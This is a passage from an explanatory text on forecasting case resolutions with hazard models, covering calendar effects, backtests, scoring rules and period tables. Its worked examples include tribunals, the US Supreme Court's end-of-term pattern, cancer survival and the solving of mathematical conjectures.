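If new cases keep arriving, the number closed each month eventually returns to normal even though the hazards don't. With these hazards, an office that opens 100 cases a month has about 340 on its list at the start of each month. If the hazards halve permanently, the list grows to about 545, and the office then closes 100 cases a month again. Someone who watched only the monthly totals would see a slump and then a full recovery, although the average wait had risen from 3.4 months to 5.4.

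A speed-up produces more rulings than forecast at first and fewer later. When every hazard rises by half, the July count is 50% above the forecast, but by October it is 41% below, because so few cases are left. The shortfall comes sooner if the speed-up lasts only a month. A one-month drive to clear cases produces 12 more rulings than forecast in July, then five fewer in August and three fewer in September. A manager who judged the drive by July alone would credit it with many rulings that were coming soon anyway.

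### Kinds of calendar effect

A permanent halving is a **step change**, in which the hazards move to a new level on one date. Averages over earlier dates then no longer describe the current hazards. Real steps can be large. SCOWstats' *The Supreme Court’s 2025-26 Term* (2026) reports that the Wisconsin Supreme Court's average time from argument to decision rose from 137 days to 167 in a single term. The court also decided fewer cases that term, so a heavier load of decisions can't explain the longer waits.

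In a **drift**, the hazards change a little every month, so the life table is always out of date. If hazards fall by 1% a month, a table that weights each month of the past two years equally gives a forecast for next month that is about 14% too high. A table from the past six months would give one only about 4% too high, but its standard errors would be twice as large because it would use a quarter of the data.

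The next table shows three other changes to the smaller tribunal's list.

| | July | August | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast made on 1 July | 24.2 | 26.2 | 22.8 |
| Hazards halve every August | 24.2 | 13.1 | 29.0 |
| Hazards halve for cases that start on or after 1 July | 22.2 | 22.4 | 18.0 |
| The tribunal can issue only 20 rulings a month | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

Seasonal effects repeat, so a forecaster can estimate them from several years of records and give each calendar month its own multiplier. The forecaster has to apply the multipliers to the hazards before calculating the expected counts. Halving the August count instead would give the right figure for August but leave the September forecast at 22.8 rulings, when the cases left over from August should raise it to 29.

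A change that affects only new cohorts, such as a rule that makes new applicants submit more evidence, is easy to miss at first. In the table, it affects only the 40 cases that started on 1 July. The count is below the forecast by 8% in July, 14% in August and 21% in September, whereas the error from a step change shrinks over these months. The error grows further as later cohorts join the list. The old life table remains correct for every case that started before the change.

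A limit on capacity, like the fixed number of hearing slots described earlier, lowers the average hazard as the list grows. If the tribunal also takes the oldest cases first, in July it rules on all 10 April cases and 10 of the 20 May cases, and no other case can get a ruling that month. A forecaster can then predict the month's total rulings from the number of slots, and when a single case will be resolved from its place in the queue.

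### Why trends in start date, wait and date look alike

A forecaster who sees hazards falling would like to know whether cases are getting harder, the office is getting slower, or long waits themselves make a ruling less likely. Records of waiting times can't always settle this, because the three clocks are linked. If c is the month in which a case starts, it reaches its k-th month of waiting in calendar month

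t = c + k − 1

The table gives invented yearly hazards for three cohorts at the end of 2025.

| Year started | First year of waiting | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.400 | 0.360 | 0.324 |
| 2024 | 0.360 | 0.324 | |
| 2025 | 0.324 | | |

The office may be slowing down by 10% every calendar year, while neither the wait nor the start date matters. Or the office may work at a steady pace, but each new cohort is harder, with a hazard 10% lower than the last, and each extra year of waiting lowers a case's hazard by 10%. Both explanations produce exactly these six numbers, and so do countless mixtures of the two.

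Suppose the logarithm of the hazard is the sum of an overall level, a wait effect, a date effect and a cohort effect. For any number s, we can add s × k to the effect of wait k, add s × c to the effect of cohort c, and subtract s × t from the effect of date t. This changes the total by s × (k + c − t), which equals s because k + c − t is always 1. Lowering the overall level by s then restores every hazard, so the data can't distinguish the new effects from the original ones. More data of the same kind would not help, because the same substitution works for every cell of a larger table.

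Only steady trends across wait, calendar date and cohort are impossible to separate. A single bad month is easy to recognise as a date effect because it lowers every cohort's hazard at the same time, even though each cohort has waited a different length of time.

If the trends continue, both explanations give a hazard of 0.292 for all three cohorts in 2026. But suppose the government now ends a series of yearly budget cuts. The hazard should stay at 0.324 if the cuts caused the decline, but still fall to 0.292 if harder cases and longer waits caused it. The forecaster has to find out from staffing records or the case files which explanation is right, or assume one and say so.

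### The Supreme Court's summer deadline

Waiting times at the US Supreme Court show both a drift and a strong seasonal pattern. The Court hears arguments from October to late April and tries to finish its rulings before its summer recess. In *The Best for Last*, Epstein, Landes and Posner (2015) found that from 1946 to 2012 it decided about 99% of cases in the same term it heard them.

Feldman (2026) reports in *The Supreme Court’s vanishing fall docket* that the average case took about 85 to 90 days from argument to decision in the early 2000s, and that this average then rose steadily to a recent peak of 122.6 days in the 2022-23 term. Feldman suggests several possible causes, including more complex cases, more separate opinions and a growing number of emergency applications, but the waiting times alone can't show which of them matter.

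In the 2025-26 term the average was about 109 days, excluding one case that the court heard twice. Comparing cases by month of argument shows which months account for the extra time.

| Month of argument | Average days to decision, 1946–2012 | Average days to decision, 2025-26 |
|---|---|---|
| November | 101 | 148 |
| January | 94 | 125 |
| April | 55 | 57 |

The older figures, from Epstein and colleagues, adjust for other differences between cases. The newer ones are plain averages of only six to ten cases each, so the comparison is rough. Still, cases from November and January took much longer than before, while cases from April took about the same time. Late April is only about nine weeks before the end of June, so April cases can't slow down much.

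Because of this drift, the court has issued fewer rulings in winter and more in early summer. Feldman found that in the terms from 2000 to 2015, the court issued between 15% and 30% of its decisions by the end of January. In 2023-24 it issued only two by then, and half of the term's decisions came in June.

This makes the elapsed wait a poor guide. Of the cases that the court heard between October and January of the 2024-25 term and that were still open after one month, 17% got a ruling in the second month. For cases heard in April, the second month of waiting is June, and the figure was 100%. A life table that ignores the date combines these two groups with others and gives a hazard of 29%, which is too high for the first group and too low for the second.

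The 2025-26 term shows how much less accurate this makes a forecast. According to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court set to release 35 rulings by July as arguments end* (2026), 35 cases were awaiting a ruling on 1 May 2026. Arguments had finished, so no new cases would join them.

The first forecast below uses the method of the earlier sections. Its life table comes from 59 cases in the 2024-25 term and measures each wait from the first of the month after argument. The table counts dismissals as rulings. It leaves out two cases that the court closed in the month of argument and one that it held over for a second argument. The six monthly hazards are 0.07, 0.29, 0.36, 0.44, 0.86 and 1.00.

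| Month of argument | Open on 1 May | Forecast for May | Actual, May | Forecast for June | Actual, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 10 | 0.7 | 0 | 2.7 | 10 |
| March | 10 | 2.9 | 4 | 2.5 | 6 |
| February | 3 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.8 | 2 |
| January | 5 | 2.2 | 1 | 2.4 | 3 |
| December | 4 | 3.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 3 |
| November | 3 | 3.0 | 2 | 0.0 | 1 |
| Total | 35 | 13.3 | 9 | 9.1 | 25 |

The forecast for June is 9.1 rulings, but the release dates in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Opinions of the Court* show 25. The forecast leaves another 12.6 cases for July or later, when the court hardly ever rules on argued cases. In fact, at most one case was left over, *Little v. Hecox*, a women's sports case that has no opinion of its own in the court's list.

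A forecaster can avoid this error by replacing the elapsed wait with the time left until the end of the term. The court held its final opinion day on or before 1 July in each of the previous five terms (Dallas 2026, *A Supreme Court status report*), so the end date is fairly predictable. On 1 May 2025 there were also 35 open cases, not counting the one held over, so the forecast for each period in 2026 is the number of those cases that the court decided in the same period a year earlier.

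| Time before the final opinion day | Forecast, from 2024-25 | Actual, 2025-26 |
|---|---|---|
| More than four weeks | 4 | 9 |
| Three or four weeks | 12 | 6 |
| Last two weeks | 19 | 19 |

By calendar month, this method forecasts 4 rulings in May and 31 in June. Its May forecast is off by 5 rulings, compared with about 4 for the life table, but its June forecast is off by only 6, compared with 16. The May forecast is based on just four rulings from one earlier term. Chance variation in the two terms together could give the forecast error a standard deviation of nearly 3 rulings, so a miss of 5 is not very surprising. Using several earlier terms would give steadier estimates, as long as they were recent enough to reflect the drift.

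The wait still contains some information. In May 2026 the court ruled on nine of the 25 cases from before April and none of the ten from April. With enough data, a forecaster could estimate h(k, t) directly for each combination of wait and weeks left, but 35 cases are too few.

A fixed deadline also means that a slow autumn should raise the forecast for spring, because any ruling not issued in autumn has to come later in the same term. In the 2025-26 term, the court issued no opinion in an argued case before January, which had happened only once before in eight decades, and observers worried that it was falling behind. But by early April, Dallas found, it had released 18 opinions, one fewer than by the same point a year earlier.

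The court tends to decide important cases at the end of the term, so the number of weeks left doesn't by itself show which cases will come last. Epstein and colleagues found this pattern whether they measured importance by newspaper coverage, by the number of briefs from outside groups or by how often the court later cited the case. For example, 24% of decisions from the last week of June made the front page of the *New York Times*, compared with 11% of those from before June.

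Part of the reason is that important cases divide the justices, and dissents take time to write. In their model, each dissent adds about 8.5 days and each concurrence about 7.5. Some clustering remained after they allowed for dissents, concurrences and the month of argument. They speculate that the justices keep polishing opinions that will affect their reputations, or that releasing several big decisions together spreads out the criticism.

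In late June 2026 eight argued cases were still undecided, and the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court continues trend of saving biggest cases for final days* (2026) describes them as the most closely watched of the term. A forecaster needs this information to forecast one famous case, but not to forecast the total. Importance is a usable covariate because reporters can usually tell in advance which cases are big. The number of dissents also predicts the wait, but nobody outside the court knows it until the ruling arrives.

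### A forecast for 206 mathematical conjectures

Mathematical conjectures have no deadline, and many stay open for a century or more. Forecasts for them rely heavily on the assumption that the future will resemble the past.

Sempere (2023) set up a test of this assumption in *Measure is unceasing* with 206 open conjectures. The only information about each conjecture is how many years it has been open. Laplace's rule gives a conjecture that has been open for n years a 1/(n + 2) chance of being solved in the next year. Compounding the yearly chances gives it an m/(n + m + 1) chance of being solved within m years. For a conjecture open for 50 years, that is 5.6% within three years and 16% within ten.

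The choice of period hardly matters at these ages, though it made a large difference for something that had waited only a year. A conjecture that has been open for 20 years has a 4.5% chance of being solved in the next year if the forecaster counts in years, and a 4.7% chance if they count in months.

Sempere simulated the total for all 206 conjectures. The last column shows the expected number if every conjecture instead had a constant hazard of 0.01 a year.

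| Period | Laplace's rule, 90% interval | Laplace's rule, 98% interval | Expected at 0.01 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 6 to 16 | 4 to 18 | 6 |
| 5 years | 11 to 24 | 9 to 27 | 10 |
| 10 years | 23 to 40 | 20 to 43 | 20 |

The constant rate comes from Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*. They collected 144 conjectures, 60 of them settled, and found that a hazard of 0.01 a year fitted reasonably well, though three other curves fitted about as well.

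Their main conclusion was that the data could not support firm forecasts, because mathematics had changed too much over the period. The number of new conjectures had grown by about 2% a year, roughly in line with the world's population, and the number of mathematicians had probably grown at least as fast. More mathematicians should raise the hazard for every conjecture over time. But the easier conjectures tend to be solved first, which lowers the average hazard of those that remain. The two effects can cancel, so that the hazard looks constant. Lists of conjectures also tend to omit those that someone solved quickly, before they could become famous, so the estimated hazards for the first years after a conjecture is posed are probably too low.

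Hisano and Sornette still offered a best guess for one problem, P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. They put the chance of an answer by 2024 at 41%. They say this figure allows for the growing number of mathematicians, but a constant 1% chance a year also gives 41% over the 53 years from 1971, when the problem was new, to 2024. If they calculated it that way, they left out the division by the survival share, S_e. The problem had already been open for 41 years by 2012, so dividing by S_e leaves only the remaining 12 years and a chance of about 11%. The problem is still open as of December 2026.

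Sempere planned to count the solved conjectures after three, five and ten years. The first count was due around the start of 2026, but Sempere does not seem to have published one. A count outside the interval would not necessarily mean that Laplace's rule was wrong, because the intervals are only about as wide as chance would make them if the conjectures were independent. They do not allow for a shock that affects many conjectures at once.

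Such a shock came in 2026. Semafor's *AI solves tens of unsolved math problems* (2026) reports that by February, AI tools had helped solve around 100 of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) reports that in July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, posed in its current form in 1939. Around the same time, according to Bespoke Labs' *ConjectureBench*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which dates from the 1970s. In November, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859.

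This is a date effect in h(k, t). Laplace's rule gives the Riemann hypothesis about a 0.6% chance of being proved in any one year because it has been open for so long. In 2026, the number of serious attempts people could make changed, and nothing about the problem's wait did. A new technique in one branch of mathematics might raise the hazard for a few related conjectures, but an AI system can work on any problem it is given. Bespoke Labs has collected 14,865 open problems for people and AI models to work on.

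These results can be added to Sempere's count only after someone checks them against the list of 206. *Math conjectures and their probabilities of survival* (Sempere, 2022) took its conjectures from Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems as of 1 November 2022, but left out many, including many conjectures about prime numbers and most problems without a substantial article of their own. The Riemann hypothesis might therefore be absent, and most of the Erdős problems probably are. AI tools found some of the Erdős solutions by searching the existing literature. If one of those problems is in the dataset and its solution was published before November 2022, Sempere's rules remove it from the list instead of counting it as a success.

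A three-year count that starts in January 2023 ends before the solutions from February 2026 onwards, so it mostly tests Laplace's rule under the old conditions. The five-year count includes 2026 and 2027. Under Laplace's rule, the expected five-year total is about 18. If AI doubled every hazard for the last two of those years, the total would rise to about 24, the top of Sempere's 90% interval. If AI multiplied the hazards by five over those two years, the total would rise to about 43, the top of the 98% interval for ten years.

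A high count in 2026 and 2027 would not by itself justify an equally high forecast for 2028. As in any speed-up, the conjectures that are easiest for AI systems will tend to be resolved first, leaving ones that are harder for the same systems. But the systems are improving quickly, which raises the hazard of the remaining conjectures. We can't tell from the counts up to 2027 which effect will be larger afterwards.

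## Detecting a changed hazard and correcting for it

An office with old records can test its forecasts on months that have already happened. This is a **backtest**, and it has four steps:

1. Choose a past date and restore the records as they stood on that day.
2. Estimate the hazards from those records alone, and forecast the next month's count.
3. Compare the forecast with the actual count.
4. Move forward one month and repeat.

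The larger tribunal opened 100 cases a month from January. By 31 March no case had entered its fourth month, so the life table had no h_4. A forecaster might have reused the third-month hazard, 0.429, for the 40 January cases about to enter their fourth month. The table compares the life table with two simple benchmarks. One repeats last month's count, and the other assumes a constant hazard equal to all rulings so far divided by all case-months at risk.

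| Month | Life table | Last month's count | Constant hazard | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 77.1 | 60 | 54.5 | 80 |
| May | 90.0 | 80 | 67.8 | 90 |
| June | 95.0 | 90 | 76.2 | 95 |

The life table is exactly right in May and June only because the invented cohorts are identical. Using last month's count as the forecast becomes more accurate each month, because intake is steady and the list is approaching a constant size. In an office that has been open for years, last month's count can be hard to improve on. If the life table isn't more accurate in a backtest, the office doesn't need one to forecast next month's total.

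*Methods for the prediction of endpoint-occurrence times in clinical trials* (Smith, 2014) applies the same design to a large HIV prevention trial, forecasting when the trial would reach set numbers of events. The forecasts start from a series of past cutoff dates. The earliest is 1.17 years into the trial, when the trial had recorded only seven events and five dropouts.

### Leaks that flatter a backtest

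A backtest overstates a method's accuracy if it uses information that wasn't available when the forecast would have been made. With the fourth-month hazard of 0.5 from the finished table, the April forecast would have been exactly 80, but the tribunal could not have known that hazard on 31 March.

Corrected records leak later information in a subtler way. Suppose a case closed in March but the clerk entered the closure in May. Today's file shows that the case had already closed by 1 April, but a forecaster working that day would have counted it as open. The only complete remedy is to save a copy of the file every month. An office without saved copies can use the date of each entry, if the system recorded it, to undo the later changes.

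Choosing a method by its backtest results also leaks information. If an analyst tries 13 models on the same 12 months and reports the best one's error, that error is low partly by luck. The analyst should choose a model using the earlier months and keep the latest ones for a single final test. Covariates can leak information too. A forecast for last August may use the staff rota published in July but not the sick leave people actually took.

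### Scoring the counts

**Coverage** is the share of actual counts that fall inside their prediction intervals. A year of monthly forecasts gives only a rough estimate of it. If 95% intervals are correct and the months are independent, nine or fewer of the 12 counts will fall inside 2% of the time. But with intervals whose true coverage is 85%, at least 11 will fall inside 44% of the time.

Counts are whole numbers, so the actual count often equals a bound exactly. *Distributional Forecasting of EU Asylum Applications with Dynamic Multivariate Count Models* (2026) checks one bound at a time with a tie-adjusted measure that in effect treats a tie as half inside and half outside.

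The office has to check coverage for the total it cares about. *Deep Negative Binomial Autoregression for Sparse Spatio-Temporal Counts* (2026) forecasts weekly cases of four infectious diseases by prefecture. The intervals for single prefectures were close to their stated coverage, but the 95% intervals for the national totals contained only 81% to 92% of the actual counts, depending on the disease. The model treats prefectures as independent given past cases, so it leaves out shocks that they all share.

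A forecaster can get perfect coverage by always giving a range of 0 to 100 rulings. A **proper scoring rule** removes the incentive to do this, because forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Two common ones for counts are:

- The **log score** is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual count.
- The **ranked probability score** looks at every possible number k. It takes the forecast probability of k or fewer events, subtracts 1 if the actual count was k or fewer (and 0 if not), squares the result and adds up the squares. For a forecast of a single number with no uncertainty, it equals the absolute error.

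Lower scores are better on both. The table shows the scores for two July forecasts for the smaller tribunal, both with a mean of 24.2. One assumes independent cases, which gives a standard deviation (SD) of 4.0. The other allows for a shared shock of 20%, which gives an SD of 6.3. Both use a normal curve to keep the arithmetic short.

| July count | Log score, SD 4.0 | Log score, SD 6.3 | Ranked probability score, SD 4.0 | Ranked probability score, SD 6.3 |
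|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 6.9 | 4.6 | 10.0 | 8.8 |

On the log score, a single month with 12 rulings cancels everything the narrow forecast gained over the wide one in five months with 24 rulings each. On the ranked probability score, it cancels only the gains from about two such months. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) explains that, in general, the log score penalizes overconfidence severely and is sensitive to outliers, while the ranked probability score treats over- and underconfidence about equally. *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data* (2018) points out that the log score of a simulated forecast is infinite if the actual count never came up in the simulations.

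Many offices use the average percentage error instead. It is undefined in a month with no events and ignores the forecast's uncertainty. *Analyzing count data using a time series model* (2020) advises against using percentage, squared or absolute errors for counts and recommends scoring the whole distribution. For counts in the hundreds, a percentage error is still a readable way to compare expected counts.

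### The observed-to-expected ratio

Suppose the smaller tribunal issues only 12 rulings in July, when it expected 24.2. The **observed-to-expected ratio** is 12 / 24.2, or 0.50.

If the cases are independent, 12 is 3.0 standard deviations below the forecast, and a count that low should occur in about one month in 1,000. If shared shocks of 20% are normal at this tribunal, 12 is just under 2 standard deviations below the forecast, and a count that low should occur in about one month in 30. A manager who checks the ratio every month would then see such a low count about every two and a half years without any lasting change. The test of the earthquake forecasts similarly compared two observed earthquakes with 9.2 expected.

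A second bad month would be much stronger evidence of a changed hazard. If August's count were also about half of what was expected, the combined shortfall would be 2.8 standard deviations, even after allowing for the shared shocks, provided that those shocks are independent from month to month.

The forecaster has to recalculate the expected count each month from the cases actually open. If a budget cut has halved every hazard, the ratio of actual to expected resolutions is then 0.50 in July, August and September. Dividing by the forecasts made on 1 July instead gives 0.50, 0.60 and 0.74, as if the tribunal were recovering.

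Splitting the ratio by elapsed wait helps show what went wrong. The table gives two ways the tribunal could have issued 12 rulings.

| Elapsed wait, e | Expected | Rulings if every case slows | Rulings if only older cases slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 6.7 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 8.6 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 24.2 | 12 | 12 |

In the third column, the ratio is near one half at every wait, which suggests a calendar effect. In the last column, only new cases are resolving normally. The estimated hazards for long waits may be too high, or something may have happened in July that affected only older cases, such as the absence of the judge who hears them.

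The forecaster can distinguish these explanations by comparing the ratio across earlier months. If the hazard has the wrong shape, the ratio is low at the same waits in every month. If there is a calendar effect, it is low on particular dates. If one cohort is unusual, its low ratio moves to a longer wait each month as the cohort ages. Steady trends cannot be separated, for the reason given in the previous section. Single cells are noisy, so with a list this small the forecaster should add up several months of observed and expected counts before computing the ratio.

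### A multiplier on every hazard

Multiplying every hazard by the same number is the correction that needs the least data. One month of data is enough to estimate that number, but using the raw ratio of 0.50 would treat all of July's shortfall as permanent. A safer estimate is between 0.50 and 1.

A standard way to get one is to assume, before seeing July's count, that the multiplier follows a **gamma distribution** with a mean of 1. This is a family of curves for positive numbers. Its weight, w, says how many expected events' worth of evidence the assumption counts for. The estimate is then

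(w + observed) / (w + expected)

With a weight of 10, this gives (10 + 12) / (10 + 24.2) = 0.64. If there are then 16 rulings in August, when 31.5 were expected, the estimate becomes (10 + 12 + 16) / (10 + 24.2 + 31.5) = 0.58.

The weight w expresses how much the office's hazards tend to change permanently. Before any data arrive, the multiplier has a standard deviation of 1/√w, which is 32% for a weight of 10. An office whose pace has barely changed in ten years should choose a larger weight.

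The formula assumes that July's count varies only through chance in individual cases. If temporary shocks of 20% also affect all cases each month, July's count is weaker evidence about August. Allowing for these shocks raises the estimate from 0.64 to about 0.70.

On 1 August the old hazards give a forecast of 31.5 rulings, and the multiplier of 0.64 reduces it to 20.2. The right forecast is 15.7 if the slowdown is permanent and 31.5 if it is over. The corrected forecast is wrong in both cases, but by less than a forecast that assumes the wrong case.

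Like the seasonal multipliers, this one applies to the hazards, not the counts. Multiplying a hazard of 0.5 by more than 2 would give a probability above 1. Raising each month's chance of staying open, 1 − h_k, to the power of the multiplier avoids this.

A single multiplier can't correct a hazard curve that has changed shape. If only the older cases have slowed down, multiplying the whole curve by 0.64 makes the forecast for new cases worse.

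### Tables from recent months

A **period table** takes every hazard from the same window of recent months, regardless of when the cases started. A period table for June takes h_1 from the cases that started in June, h_2 from those that started in May, and so on. Cases already open when the window begins are late entrants, so they enter the table at the wait they had reached by then. Cases still open when the window ends are censored.

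A period table for June removes the distortion that the flu outbreak caused in the larger tribunal's ordinary life table, and gives exactly half the normal hazard in every row. But it estimates the third-month hazard from 70 cases instead of 280, which roughly doubles the standard error. If the outbreak ended in June, the table would also forecast far too few resolutions for July.

National life expectancy figures are the most familiar period table. They combine this year's death rates at every age, because waiting for a whole generation to die would give an answer decades out of date. Cancer registries had the same problem. *Long-term cancer patient survival achieved by the end of the 20th century* (Brenner and Hakulinen, 2001) compared three survival estimates from Finnish records. The cohort estimate uses only patients diagnosed long enough ago for complete follow-up. The complete estimate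 adds more recent patients, censoring those still alive, so it corresponds to the life table used so far. The figures below are relative survival, which allows for deaths from other causes.

| Cancer and period | Cohort | Complete | Period, 1995–97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast, 20 years | 40.8% | 51.7% | 61.8% |
| Colon, 10 years | 43.1% | 48.9% | 55.6% |
| Lung, 5 years | 9.7% | 9.8% | 9.6% |

All three estimates agree for lung cancer, where survival had hardly changed, but they differ widely where treatment had improved. A higher estimate isn't necessarily more accurate, so a backtest is needed to tell which is best.

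*Up-to-date survival curves of children with cancer by period analysis* (Brenner, 2003) tested both methods on American records. For children diagnosed in 1985–1989, the ten-year survival estimates available at the time were 10.2 to 13.5 percentage points too low with the cohort method and 0.6 to 3.5 points too low with the period method. The test does not account for delays in registering cases and deaths, so a real forecaster in 1989 would have had somewhat older data for both methods.

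Brenner, Söderman and Hakulinen (2002), in *Use of period analysis for providing more up-to-date estimates*, found the same in a larger test on 371,849 Finnish patients. Wherever survival was rising strongly, period estimates were consistently closer to the survival later observed. For a forecaster, the complete estimate is the fairest comparison because it uses more data. Brenner and Hakulinen (2006), in *Period estimates of cancer patient survival are more up-to-date than complete estimates*, found that period estimates were more current than complete estimates of equal precision, and more precise when both were equally current.

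These results are strong, but they mostly concern hazards that fell steadily for decades, and even then the period estimates lagged behind the change. Brenner also notes that the estimates could be too optimistic for a while if a new treatment only postponed deaths. A tribunal that cleared its easy cases early could produce the opposite error, because its recent hazards would be too high for the cases that remained.

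The COVID-19 pandemic is a harder case because the most recent window was abnormal. Screening stopped, diagnoses came late and some patients got different treatment. In *The long-lasting impacts of the COVID-19 pandemic on population-based cancer survival*, Stannard, Lambert and colleagues (2024) warn against using raw survival figures from those years and say it is not yet clear how to correct them.

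### How far back to look

To find which window gives the smallest total error, suppose the larger tribunal has the previous section's drift of 1% a month and issues about 95 rulings a month. Chance in individual cases then shifts each month's overall level by about 8%, and shared shocks of 20% raise that to 22%. The last two columns combine the bias and the random error by adding their squares and taking the square root.

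| Window | Bias from old data | Total error, no shared shocks | Total error, 20% shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.0% | 5.1% | 12.6% |
| 6 months | 3.6% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 12 months | 6.8% | 7.2% | 9.2% |
| 24 months | 13.7% | 13.8% | 14.4% |

The best window is about five months without shared shocks and about nine with them, because averaging out the shocks takes more months. It also depends on the speed of the drift, which the office rarely knows, so the practical way to choose a window is to backtest several lengths.

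Down-weighting older months avoids a sharp cutoff. The analyst multiplies each month's rulings and its number at risk by a weight that shrinks with age, such as 1 for the latest month, 0.9 for the month before and 0.81 for the month before that, then divides the weighted total of rulings by the weighted total at risk. Under a steady drift, a weight of 0.9 a month gives about the same bias and random error as a plain 19-month window. After a step change, the weighted table responds faster at first because recent months count for more, but the months before the change always keep some weight, while the window drops them completely after 19 months.

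An office with several types of case can also use all its data to estimate how the types differ, and only recent data to estimate the baseline hazard. Booth, Riley and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal recalibration for improving prognostic model development and risk predictions*, modelled deaths from colon cancer in the United States with data from 1996 to 2005. Restricting the data to 2004–2005 left 2,900 deaths to analyse instead of 12,040, and roughly doubled the standard errors for the effects of age, tumour stage and other characteristics. Temporal recalibration instead estimates those effects from all ten years, then re-estimates only the baseline hazard from the last two.

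The test used 5,601 patients diagnosed in 2006. Over ten years, the model fitted to the full data predicted 17% too many deaths, the model fitted to recent data (a period analysis) 10% too many, and the combined method 9% too many. The combined method therefore predicted the total only slightly better than the period analysis. Its advantage is that it estimates the effects more precisely, but it assumes that those effects have stayed the same.

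### Terms for the date and the season

With more data, a regression can estimate the effects of wait and date together. Each case contributes one row for every month it was open, marked 1 if it had its event that month and 0 if it didn't. A common form is

log[h / (1 − h)] = a_k + b_t + c × x

Here a_k depends on the month of waiting, b_t depends on the date, and x is a characteristic of the case. *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (2026) uses a closely related model to study how long violent events in Africa take to enter a conflict database.

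Terms for the calendar date can capture effects that a table organized by wait would spread across different waits. *Machine learning in an expectation-maximisation framework for nowcasting* (2025) simulates a holiday on day 17, when people report fewer events. The dip appears after a wait of seven days for events that happened on day 10, and after two days for events that happened on day 15.

A forecast needs b_t for a month that hasn't happened. Data from past Augusts can provide an estimate for next August, but there is no such data for a new budget cut. CDC's *Practical Modeling Concepts for Public Health Video 4* (2026) likewise says that reporting delays can be adjusted for weekends and holidays, but that unexpected disruptions are harder to adjust for. A trend in b_t can be extended, but the forecast then depends on the trend continuing.

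A smooth curve can represent a seasonal effect without a separate term for every month. *Bridging Forecast Accuracy and Inventory KPIs* (2026), which simulates demand for spare parts, multiplies the baseline hazard by such a curve and lets it differ between regions and parts.

Shan, Hong and Meeker (2020), in *Seasonal Warranty Prediction Based on Recurrent Event Data*, tested seasonal terms on real warranty claims for two products. The products can fail more than once, so the model forecasts repeated events, but the monthly multipliers work the same way. They fitted 13 models and held back the last 12 months of data. The table gives the average percentage error in the monthly forecasts.

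| Model | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the unit only | 15.3% | 31.2% |
| Age and calendar month | 14.1% | 17.2% |
| Also country (A) or model year (B) | 11.8% | 15.3% |
| Best of the 13 models | 11.5% | 15.1% |

Adding calendar month almost halved the error for Product B but made little difference for Product A, where country mattered more. The errors in the last row are slightly optimistic, because the best model was chosen on the same 12 months used to measure them. The extra complexity also gained little. Product A's best model, which let the seasonal pattern differ between four groups of states and provinces, took about nine times as long to fit as the model in the row above and improved the error by 0.3 points.

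The intervals did less well, containing nine of 12 monthly counts for Product A and seven of 12 for Product B, too few for a 90% or 95% interval. Shan and colleagues suspect that late reports lowered Product B's counts for June and July 2017, and that its April and May counts were high because many owners made claims just before their warranties expired. The company's records included the expiry dates, so a later model could use them as a covariate known in advance. Shan and colleagues' model also had only two years of data from which to estimate Product B's seasonal pattern.

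### Setting the past aside

Sometimes the forecaster knows something about the next period that past data don't reflect. If four of a tribunal's ten judges leave on 31 July, August's hazards will probably be about 0.6 times their usual level, and the forecaster would lose months by waiting for the ratio to show this. Similarly, when AI systems began to solve old conjectures in 2026, forecasters had reason to stop relying on the conjectures' past hazards, although nobody could have said how much to raise them.

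A direct judgement is most useful when it concerns a specific mechanism, such as staff, slots, deadlines or rules. A feeling that cases are "about to move" is a much weaker basis for a correction. The forecaster should write down the judged multiplier and a range before the month begins, then score the corrected forecast alongside the uncorrected one. After a year or two, the scores will show whether the judgements helped.

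The judgement can also replace the 1 in the shrunken multiplier. With a judged multiplier of m, the formula becomes

(w × m + observed) / (w + expected)

If the judges leave and the forecaster sets m to 0.6 and w to 10, a first month with 12 rulings against 24.2 expected gives a multiplier of (6 + 12) / (10 + 24.2) = 0.53. The life table still determines how those rulings divide between new and old cases, unless the departing judges handled a particular kind of case, which would then need a separate multiplier.
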